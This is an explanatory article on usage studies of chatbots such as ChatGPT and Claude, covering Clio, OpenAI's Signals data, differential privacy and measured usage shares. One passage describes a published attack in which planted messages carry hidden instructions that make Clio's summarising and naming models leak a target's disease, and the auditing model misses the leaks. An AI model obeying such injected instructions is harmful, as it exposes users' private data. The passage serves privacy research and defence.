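# How People Use General-Purpose Language Models: The Usage Studies and What They Can Show About Safety

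## What usage studies measure and why safety engineers ask for it

A usage study measures what people do with a language model after its developer has released it. Researchers sample conversations or survey people, sort the uses they find into categories such as coding, schoolwork or health advice, and calculate each category's usage share, the fraction of uses that fall into it. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish these figures for their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. Outside researchers use public collections of chats, chat histories that volunteers provide, and surveys.

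Much of this work serves economists, who want to know in which kinds of job people use the models. Safety engineers want it because people can do so many things with a model that nobody can list in advance everything worth testing before release or every kind of abuse worth watching for afterwards. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced a tool for analysing conversations in bulk, gave an early statement of this reason.

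California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) permitted Mercedes-Benz to offer DRIVE PILOT, which drives the car while a human stays behind the wheel, ready to take over when prompted. The permit covers designated highways in daylight at up to 40 miles an hour, and excludes city streets, construction zones, flooded roads, and heavy rain or fog. A tester can learn from the permit which driving conditions to test. A general-purpose language model usually comes with no such specific description of its use. Its developer forbids some uses and trains the model to refuse some requests, but people may otherwise type whatever they like. Records of what they type might fill this gap, but that is uncertain because some dangerous uses are rare and the mix of uses can change within months.

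### What the designer permits and what users do

Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system should work safely its operational design domain, or operating domain for short. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, uses a definition that includes limits on place, weather and time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. For example, DRIVE PILOT's operating domain is highways in daylight at up to 40 miles an hour.

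According to *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022), a manufacturer can guarantee a given level of safety only inside a domain that it has clearly specified and tested. All thirteen practitioners interviewed for the paper, most of them from car makers and suppliers, accepted the industry's standard definition of a domain, but all of them mentioned that the industry has no standard format for writing one down. The standard that contains this definition also grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. DRIVE PILOT is level 3. At level 5 the domain is "unlimited", as it roughly is for a chatbot open to any question.

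An operational profile is the set of uses a system receives, with the probability of each. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) defined it for software testing as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. Because testers can't try every input to a sizeable program, Musa and Ackerman proposed that they draw test cases in proportion to the profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and continue until they can conclude from a statistical model, at a chosen level of confidence, that the failure rate is below the target. In their worked example, testers saw 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time and repaired faults along the way. Musa and Ackerman could then state with 95 per cent confidence that the remaining rate was at most 1.467 failures an hour.

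A number like that holds for only one profile. Suppose a cash machine's software fails in 1 of 10,000 withdrawals and 1 of 100 deposits. If 95 per cent of transactions are withdrawals and 5 per cent are deposits, about 6 transactions in 10,000 fail. If deposits rise to 20 per cent, about 21 in 10,000 fail, more than three times as many, even though the software is the same.

The operating domain is the set of uses the designer permits, while the operational profile describes how people actually use the system. Actual use may cover only part of the domain or go outside it. A driver may use DRIVE PILOT only in the morning jam on one road, which is a small part of its domain. Chatbot users sometimes do things the developer has forbidden. In late September 2024, for example, Anthropic found and removed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. A car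 can largely enforce its domain because it can measure its own speed and position and block activation outside the permitted conditions. A chatbot often has little more than the text to go on, and a novelist and a poisoner may ask about poisons in the same words.

They also change in different ways. The German transport authority raised DRIVE PILOT's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h in December 2024, after the approval tests described in TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). An operational profile changes whenever users' habits do, without anyone's approval. This change over time is called drift.

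Vehicle regulators want both a stated domain and records of use. The European Commission uses the term "in-service monitoring" for collecting data on how safely an automated driving system performs in the field. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026, described in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously after deployment and report on it. Musa and Ackerman had already suggested in 1989 that suppliers build usage meters into their software to count transactions or commands. In cars, though, such records are used to check a domain that someone has already written, and using them in place of a domain is a much bolder step.

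### Hazards, exposure and safety cases

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system's use could lead to harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, defines a hazard as a condition that can result in harm, and assesses its risk from its severity and probability. One of Khlaaf's examples is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity of this hazard "critical" and its likelihood "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. The likelihoods are the weak point, because Khlaaf leaves the method for determining them to later research.

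One ingredient of a likelihood is exposure: how often, or for how many people, the circumstances arise in which a given failure could cause harm. Suppose that a model sometimes gets children's medicine doses wrong. The exposure is the number of parents who ask. With invented figures, if 10,000 parents ask in a day, the model errs for one in 500 of them, and one error in 20 ends in a harmful dose, then

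10,000 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 1 harmed child a day.

A usage study could supply the 10,000. The error rate has to come from tests of the model, and the last factor from a third source, because the log usually ends before the child takes the medicine.

Many uses are rare, each with a very small share of usage, and together they form the long tail. In a sample of one million Claude conversations, Anthropic found one category, web and mobile app development, that accounted for more than 10 per cent. It also found thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints. A small share can still mean a large number of events. Users were sending ChatGPT roughly 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, so a use that makes up one message in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. In vehicle law, the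 European Commission's "critical scenarios" already include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability.

Developers can bring such findings together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It sketches one for a model available to anyone with a free online account, where the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million a year. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. These can include assumptions about how people will use the system, which a usage study can support or undermine. Buhl and colleagues accept that the setting may include many users who can use the model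 however they like, whereas Khlaaf considers the risks of a general model intractable to evaluate until someone defines an operating domain.

### Where the figures come from

The largest studies use developers' logs, which are the conversations stored on a company's own servers. They cover enormous numbers of users, but outsiders see only the totals that the company chooses to publish. Anyone can read and re-analyse public chat collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, though Anthropic points out that they capture only specific contexts and uses. Some people also export their own chat histories and donate them to researchers. Donated histories can show one person's use over months, perhaps alongside that person's answers to a questionnaire, but they cover only people who volunteer. Surveys can cover what logs don't contain, such as why someone asked or what they did with the answer,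 but they depend on respondents' memory and candour. Anthropic (2026) explains in the June edition of its Economic Index reports that it added a survey in April because it could not see Claude's effects outside user sessions.

A study can't measure anything outside its sampling frame, the traffic or people from which it could draw its sample. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for instance, uses messages from ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals generally manage for themselves. It excludes enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. A larger sample from the same accounts would not correct this, because it would still exclude those uses. Anthropic's June report has a wider frame in this respect, covering ordinary chat, Cowork (an agent product for office work) and the API,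 the interface through which other software calls the model.

### Units and labels

The unit of count is what a study treats as one use: a message, a conversation, a session, a token (the fragment of a word in which models process text), an action or a person. The choice of unit can greatly change a result. Suppose a service has two users in a day. One sends forty messages in a single coding conversation, and the other asks one question about a drug dose. Coding then makes up forty of the forty-one messages but only one of the two conversations.

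| Unit of count | Coding | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Conversation | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Message | 40 of 41 (97.6%) | 1 of 41 (2.4%) |

The drug question makes up half of the conversations but only a fortieth of the messages. If the programmer had opened a new chat for each of four bugs, the question's share of conversations would have dropped to 20 per cent, even though the same people sent the same messages. A single answer with a wrong dose can do harm, but a count of messages gives it little weight beside the programmer's debugging. For the concern that people come to depend on a chatbot for company, a count of people is the more natural start, together with some measure of how much each of them uses it.

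Published figures use different units. OpenAI's Signals data give shares of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, part of the same programme, calculates shares over adult users who were active in the seven days before the start of each month. Anthropic sampled conversations for its fourth Economic Index report. News reports can blur the units. Search Engine Journal, for example, wrote that information-seeking "messages" made up 24 per cent of ChatGPT "conversations". Comparing percentages from different companies therefore requires checking the unit first, and then the sampling frame.

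A million conversations are too many for people to sort by hand, and privacy is a reason not to have people read them. Developers therefore use a model-based classifier, a language model prompted to assign each message or conversation to a category. For its *Economic primitives* report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the purpose was work, education or personal use, and whether Claude had succeeded at the task. The resulting usage shares depend on both what people did and how accurately the classifier labelled it. Classifiers do make mistakes, as when Anthropic's safety systems sometimes flagged talk of combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons as harmful.

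The categories often come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, tasks and work activities. OpenAI, for example, publishes the monthly share of messages in each O*NET "intermediate work activity". This is useful to economists because it links chats to jobs. It is less useful to safety engineers because O*NET covers what a nurse or pharmacist does with medicines at work, but has no occupation code for a parent caring for a feverish child.

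### Chronology

The first public chat datasets appeared in 2023; Anthropic names two, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Anthropic announced Clio on 12 December 2024. The recurring series developed in 2025. Anthropic (2025) published an Economic Index report on 15 September, and OpenAI's study with Harvard researchers on ChatGPT came out the same month.

The fourth Economic Index report, *Economic primitives*, followed on 15 January 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Research* page lists a fifth, *Learning curves*, which covers use in February 2026. The Economic Index Survey began in April, and the next report appeared in June. Version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data, updated on 26 October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026.

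## How developers analyse conversations without people reading them

Anthropic and OpenAI both use language models to sort conversations. Anthropic's tool, Clio, groups similar conversations and then has a model name each group, so it can find uses that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI instead sorts messages into categories it wrote beforehand, which can't reveal new kinds of use but make it much easier to guarantee privacy mathematically.

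### Clio, step by step

Anthropic starts a Clio run with a random sample. It can sample conversations directly, which gives each one an equal chance of being included, or it can sample Claude's replies and keep one entry per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included.

Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads each sampled conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Anthropic calls these attributes "facets". The answer about the user's request is at most two sentences long, and Anthropic prompts the model to leave out contact details and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places.

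A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A question about a broken dishwasher ends up close to one about a broken washing machine and far from one about trigonometry. Clio then groups the embeddings with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its choices of k secret because knowing them would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming their own cluster.

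Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* gives no numbers for these minimums, only a requirement for "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that used a minimum of 50 conversations per cluster.

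A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. Clio also prompts it to leave out private information. Another prompted model then checks the descriptions, and Clio removes every cluster whose description still contains private details.

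Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio also arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it. Clio repeats this until only a few dozen categories remain at the top.

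One of Anthropic's examples, from the public WildChat collection, shows why Clio has several safeguards. A player of the online game Jailbreak asked why a crew would want ranked matches while the top crews were online. The first model's summary included the game's name, although the prompt forbids proper nouns. The cluster's name, "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", did not include it.

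The whole process costs an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. People still read some conversations. Anthropic's staff read 200 to check Clio's summaries, and a small number of authorised employees can open conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged for breaking the rules. For safety work, Anthropic uses a version of Clio that has no minimum cluster sizes or final audit, and it can trace the results back to individual accounts.

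### Clio's accuracy and privacy tests

Anthropic tested the individual steps by hand. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate. The errors came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that on average about 3 per cent of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

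Anthropic tested the steps together on conversations written by Claude, so that it knew their topics in advance. Claude wrote 19,476 ordinary conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94 per cent of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent in Georgian to 95.4 per cent in English. On 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84 per cent across 18 categories. Some of these categories overlapped, and Anthropic suspects that Claude's evasiveness made both the test conversations and the sorting worse.

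This is good evidence that Clio measures large categories well. A safety engineer can learn little from it about small ones, because the 20 ordinary categories averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each, or 5 per cent of the set. Anthropic also gave Clio the correct top-level categories. When Clio had to generate its own, it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with troubleshooting technology.

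To check privacy, Anthropic had a model rate text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3, for details that could fit a few thousand people, counts as acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the raw text scored 1 or 2. In the first summaries, the figure was about 1.5 per cent, and no cluster description scored below 4. The rater was right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

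Those leaks are accidental. Anthropic did not report a test in which someone deliberately tries to make Clio reveal a secret, but it acknowledged that private details might get through if several safeguards failed on the same text, which is what an attacker would try to cause.

### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues built such an attack. For example, an attacker might know a woman's age and one of her symptoms, know that she has asked Claude about it, and want to learn her disease. The attacker sends Claude 49 messages that mention her age, gender and symptom, so that Clio will probably group them with her conversation. Hidden instructions in each message tell the first model to copy the text without rephrasing it, and tell the model that describes the cluster to include the patient's details. If her conversation joins the 49, the cluster reaches the minimum of 50 and Clio publishes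 a description that includes her disease. If it doesn't, Clio discards the cluster and the attacker learns nothing.

For ethical reasons, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio and used 100 invented medical conversations. They mixed each one with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and tried four families of models inside Clio. This table shows the results when the attacker knew one symptom and guessed only after finding a disease in a matching description.

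| Models inside the copy of Clio | Conversations where the attacker named a disease | Correct when named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure of 65 per cent comes from Qwen, a model for which nobody had tuned Clio's prompts. The 17 per cent figure for Claude comes from a setup closer to Anthropic's own system. The attack's success rate also falls as the data set grows. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack worked on 26 per cent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 per cent among 10,000 and 2 per cent among 100,000. Anthropic's published analysis of general Claude use covered a million conversations. Sampling makes the attack harder still. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in a hundred, an attacker would have to send about 4,900 messages to get 49 into the sample, and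 the target's own conversation would have only a one in a hundred chance of being included.

The result for Clio's last safeguard, the auditing model, is more worrying because it doesn't depend on these odds. Annamalai and colleagues gave the model the 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and rated more than half 5 out of 5. Its stated reasons were that age and gender are common information and that the descriptions contained no names. The result partly reflects a disagreement over what counts as private. A disease, an age and a gender may fit thousands of people, but they identify someone to an attacker who already knows the rest. In a second test, the attackers tried to extract API keys, which programs use as passwords, and recovered 56 of 100.

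Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publication. By their account, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access to Clio. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Outside auditors hired for the pilot failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations, and that wider access gives more people a reason to attempt the attack. One of the group, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped design a rival to Clio, described below. The attack is convincing evidence that Clio's safeguards can fail together, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it against a chosen person at Anthropic's scale.

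### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI first runs the messages through an automated tool that removes personal information. A model then labels each sampled message, using the earlier messages in the conversation as context because a message such as "make it shorter" means little alone. One prompt has the model judge whether the user's last message is probably part of paid work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. Other prompts have it sort messages by topic, by O*NET work activity, and by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or merely expressing something. OpenAI's researchers see the labels but never the raw text.

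For its 2025 study with Harvard researchers, OpenAI also linked usage to aggregated data on users' employment and education. It did this in a clean room, a closed computing environment where analysts can query combined data but take out only totals. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the company published only results that covered at least 100 users.

Fixed labels limit what an attacker can extract, because a model that can answer only "1" or "0" can't be made to print somebody's diagnosis. OpenAI's prompts also tell the model to ignore any instructions inside the conversation. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could still create fake users to push a group with one real member over the minimum of 100, then work out what that member had done. They outlined this attack but did not try it.

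### Differential privacy

Another, older problem with minimum group sizes is that comparing two counts can expose one person, even when both counts meet the minimum. Suppose a company reports every week how many employees have asked its chatbot about HIV, but only when the number is above 100. The number was 112 last week and is 113 this week, and exactly one person has joined the company in between. Anyone who compares the two reports can infer that the newcomer asked about HIV.

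The company could prevent this by adding a small random number to each count before it publishes. A rise from 112 to 113 would then probably be chance. Differential privacy is a way of stating how much protection such noise gives. Let x be a data set and x′ the same data set with one record added or removed. Let M be the procedure that turns data into published figures, and E any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every E,

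Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much including your record can change the probability of any result the company publishes. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With ε = 2, no result can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely with your record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that your record was in the data could become at most 88 per cent sure after seeing the result. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for results that break this limit.

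The definition must hold for every possible data set, including one that an attacker has filled with fake messages. Minimum group sizes do not protect against this attack.

### The noise in OpenAI's figures

OpenAI applies differential privacy to Signals, its public usage data. The documentation for version 1.0 describes a sample of 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI sets ε at 2 and δ at 1/N, where N is the number of messages the studied users sent in the period.

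OpenAI first calculates how much one message can change the published tables. A single message may count towards its topic, its sender's age group, work or non-work use, and so on. OpenAI produces 24 such breakdowns, but some exclude each other, since no message comes from both India and the United States, and it allows for 21 at most. Messages from some days also carry extra weight to correct for changes in logging, up to 1.5. One message can therefore change 21 counts by 1.5 each. OpenAI combines these changes as a straight-line distance, which it calls the sensitivity:

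Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) = √47.25 ≈ 6.87.

It then adds to each count a random number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The value of σ must satisfy

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. OpenAI converts the noisy counts into shares afterwards.

The sampling itself also protects people, because most messages never enter the sample and nobody outside knows which ones do. OpenAI takes advantage of this to add less noise. If s is the fraction of messages sampled, it replaces ε and δ in the formula with

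ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s) and δ′ = δ/s.

Users sent 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 75 billion in a 30-day month. A sample of 100,000 is one message in 750,000, which gives ε′ ≈ 15.4 and δ′ = 1/100,000. With these values, the formula gives σ ≈ 2.4 messages. σ depends little on N, since 10 billion messages a month would give 2.7. Without the allowance for sampling, σ would be about 22.

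This table compares the noise with ordinary sampling error, the variation between one random sample and another. All errors are standard deviations, given as a percentage of the count.

| Messages in the category | Noise (σ = 2.4) | Noise without the sampling allowance (σ = 22) | Sampling error | Share of 100,000, rounded as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240% | 2,200% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 10 | 24% | 220% | 32% | 0.000 |
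| 100 | 2.4% | 22% | 10% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.24% | 2.2% | 3% | 0.010 |

The noise is small, exceeding sampling error only in categories with fewer than about six messages. It makes no practical difference in the worldwide table of topics. It matters most in tables that divide the sample into small groups, such as topics within a US state. If a small state contributes 200 messages and 4 of them concern one topic, the true share is 2 per cent, but noise alone could easily make the reported share 0 or 4 per cent.

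The guarantee covers single messages, so it weakens for someone who sends many messages on the same subject. Sampling helps, because even a person who sends 1,000 messages a month has only about a 1 in 750 chance that any of them enters the sample. Setting δ = 1/N is also loose in theory, because a procedure that published one of the N messages in full, chosen at random, could meet it. OpenAI's procedure publishes only noisy totals, so it doesn't fail in that way.

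*Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) lists version 3.0 as the current release of Signals. If the sample were ten times as large and the settings were the same as in version 1.0, σ would rise only to about 3 messages while the counts grew tenfold, so the noise would matter even less.

### A differentially private version of Clio

This method is simple to apply when the categories are fixed and the output is a table of counts. Anthropic said it did without a formal guarantee for Clio because Clio's output is free text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *URANIA*. Their system, built at Google, adds noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it checks whether a cluster is large enough to keep. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the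 keyword counts. A second model writes the cluster's description from only the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversations.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio on the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. With a total ε of about 17, a very weak privacy guarantee, topic coverage was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a total ε of about 5, coverage was 0.078, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The keyword method scored 0.907 without any noise, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the private version of k-means, which places many cluster centres far from any conversation.

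Urania's surviving descriptions are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, for example, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model acting as judge chose Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons. This is weak evidence that they are better, because the same judge gave both systems an average below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately, and Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail.

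The Urania paper's own privacy test found little difference between Urania and a simplified version of Clio. The test measured how well an attack could detect from the output whether one sensitive conversation had been among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. The stronger attack by Annamalai and colleagues found a clearer difference. Every disease it named was correct against Clio, compared with 15 to 51 per cent against Urania with ε = 25, depending on the model, because the noise in Urania sometimes puts an unrelated disease into a description. With ε = 50, the attack on the Qwen version was again correct every time. Both settings guarantee much less privacy than OpenAI's ε of 2.

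Google has nevertheless used Urania to analyse prompts for making and editing images, as described in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). Other researchers are trying to improve on Urania. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania, and notes that earlier work mostly handles one attribute at a time. Such single-attribute methods can count the conversations about medicine and the conversations from teenagers, but not the conversations in which teenagers ask about medicine.

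### The uses that drop out

For a safety engineer, the main drawback of these protections is that they can hide rare uses. If Clio's minimum were 50 conversations, a use would need to appear in at least 50 of a sample of a million, or one in 20,000, to get its own cluster. Even that may not be enough, because k-means assigns every conversation to some centre and may put rare ones into a larger cluster nearby. They still count towards that cluster's total, but the model that names the cluster is given only 50 of its summaries and told to choose a name that fits most of them. Anthropic warns that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

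OpenAI's methods hide rare uses in other ways. For privacy and robustness, OpenAI merges rare work activities into "Other IWA" (intermediate work activity). It also combines 24 topic labels into seven before publication. A parent's question about a medicine dose first gets a label that also covers fitness and beauty, and is then counted under "Practical Guidance" along with tutoring and brainstorming. Finally, OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places, so anything below 0.05 per cent becomes zero. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that could include a use with more than a million daily messages.

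Differential privacy requires none of these last three steps. Once OpenAI has added the noise, it could publish more decimal places without weakening the guarantee, and it could list every work activity separately because the O*NET categories are public and fixed in advance. The smallest figures would be unreliable, but readers could tell a use with 40 sampled messages from one with none. Clio's omissions are harder to fix because its cluster names come from the conversations themselves. The safety version of Clio keeps smaller groups, so Anthropic's staff can find them, but outsiders have only the published clusters.

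## What developers' chat data show people doing

Only common categories remain after these privacy steps, and both companies regularly publish figures for them. People mostly use ChatGPT for advice, writing and facts. Claude gets far more computing work, although part of the difference comes from how the two companies count.

### ChatGPT

Version 3.0 of OpenAI's Signals data draws on a sample of 1 million messages a month from individual accounts. Search Engine Journal (2026) reported these shares for September 2026:

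| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.1% |
| Writing | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 20.2% |
| Everything else | 30.3% |

"Everything else" covers technical help, images and other media, self-expression, and messages that fit no category. A separate label, applied across all topics, marks 32.2 per cent of messages as work. With a million messages, the sampling error on a share of 20 per cent is about 0.04 percentage points, so chance hardly affects these figures, but definitions and exclusions affect them much more.

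OpenAI separates practical guidance from seeking information by whether the answer should be the same for everyone. The qualifying times for the Boston Marathon count as information, while a training plan for a particular runner counts as guidance. A tester can check the qualifying times against a reference, but needs expert judgement and details about the runner to say whether the plan is safe. Practical guidance, the largest category, is therefore also one of the harder ones to test. OpenAI counts facts, recipes and questions about products together as seeking information, and publishes only the total.

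*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, covers May 2024 to June 2025. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations, drew one message from each, and had GPT-5-mini label it. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2 per cent of messages, how-to advice 8.5 per cent, programming 4.2 per cent and mathematical calculations 3 per cent. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it. Users asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of all messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 per cent, and did neither in 11 per cent.

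Uses rank differently at work. In mid-2025, writing made up about 40 per cent of work messages and practical guidance 24 per cent. In September 2026, seeking information made up 15.2 per cent of work messages, compared with 20.2 per cent of all messages.

### Claude

Anthropic's latest figures come from two reports that used different samples and labels. For *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from both Claude.ai, its chat product for the public, and its API between 5 and 12 February 2026. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35 per cent of the Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic reported in January that the figure for November 2025 was 34 per cent, and that a single O*NET task, modifying software to correct errors, accounted for 6 per cent. The next largest occupational group in November was education and libraries, at 15 per cent,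 mostly help with coursework and preparing teaching materials.

Of the February conversations, 42 per cent were personal and 12 per cent were coursework, which leaves 46 per cent for work. Coursework had been 19 per cent in November, and Anthropic attributes part of the drop to students' winter holidays. A one-week sample can't average out seasonal changes like this. In the June report, personal use also varied within the week, from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, when more people asked for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

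For that June report, Anthropic sampled chat and Cowork conversations every day and labelled each by the main thing Claude produced, using more than 30 categories. The most common were explanations (17 per cent of conversations), documents and reports (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). Code and other technical work together made up about a sixth. The most common output was documents in work conversations (20 per cent) and explanations in personal ones (25 per cent). More than 80 per cent of the conversations that produced guidance were personal, so Claude users, too, seek most of their advice outside work.

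These conversations vary widely in length. A typical explanation uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation, while building an app uses more than three times as many as the median. Work conversations that Anthropic matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those matched to statistical assistants' tasks. If use were measured in tokens, questions about medicines would therefore make up a very small share compared with software and data work.

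Both companies also report how concentrated use is, but their figures can't be compared directly because their categories differ in breadth. Anthropic had seen more than 3,000 narrow O*NET tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 19 per cent of conversations in February. OpenAI sorted ChatGPT messages into 165 broad O*NET activities, and the ten most common made up 51.1 per cent of classified work messages in the third quarter of 2026, on average across 74 countries. If use were spread evenly, the top ten would make up about 0.3 per cent of use on Claude.ai and 6 per cent on ChatGPT. Claude's actual share is more than 50 times the even share, and ChatGPT's is about 8 times. A tester can't use either figure to work out how many uses would cover most of the traffic without also knowing how broad each use is.

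Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft, analysed chats with the company's assistant, Copilot. Chatterji and colleagues describe this work as concentrating on workplace tasks, much like Anthropic's early reports. They also cite estimates that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as either Claude or Copilot in April 2025, so its usage data come closest of the three to showing what an average chatbot user does.

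### People and accounts outside the samples

Signals leaves out enterprise accounts, Codex, and every account without a declared age of at least 18, so it omits children who give their real age and adults who never gave one. The methodology for the first release, also by Chatterji and colleagues, excludes conversations users have deleted, deactivated or banned accounts, and people who opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. The 2025 study had almost the same exclusions, but it kept accounts with no declared age and dropped people who used ChatGPT without logging in, whom it describes as a minority.

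Anthropic's API figures cover only traffic that comes to it directly. They omit businesses that reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

Leaving out a large group can shift the common categories. Suppose that enterprise accounts sent one message for every four in the Signals frame, and that 90 per cent of those messages concerned work. The work share of the combined traffic would then be

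0.8 × 32.2% + 0.2 × 90% = 43.8%,

instead of 32.2 per cent.

Leaving out a small group has little effect on a common category but can greatly distort a rare one. Banned accounts are the clearest example, because companies ban accounts for breaking the rules. Suppose that banned accounts sent one message in 1,000, that a tenth of those messages asked for help with fraud, and that only one in 100,000 of all other messages did. Fraud would then make up about 11 in every 100,000 messages, but only one in 100,000 if the banned accounts were left out. Leaving them out would change the share for practical guidance, which is 28.1 per cent, by less than 0.1 percentage points. Signals therefore describes ordinary use well but is a poor guide to how often people misuse ChatGPT.

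The effect of the opt-outs is harder to predict. People with something sensitive to discuss may be more likely to opt out or delete the conversation afterwards, in which case health and legal problems would be more common than the figures suggest. The published shares can't confirm this. Signals includes children's conversations with ChatGPT only when the children lied about their age.

### Why ChatGPT and Claude look so different

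Programming made up 4.2 per cent of the ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study. Chatterji and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from early 2025, in which coding made up 33 per cent of work-related Claude conversations. They believe the two services have different kinds of users, but they also note that Anthropic counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task.

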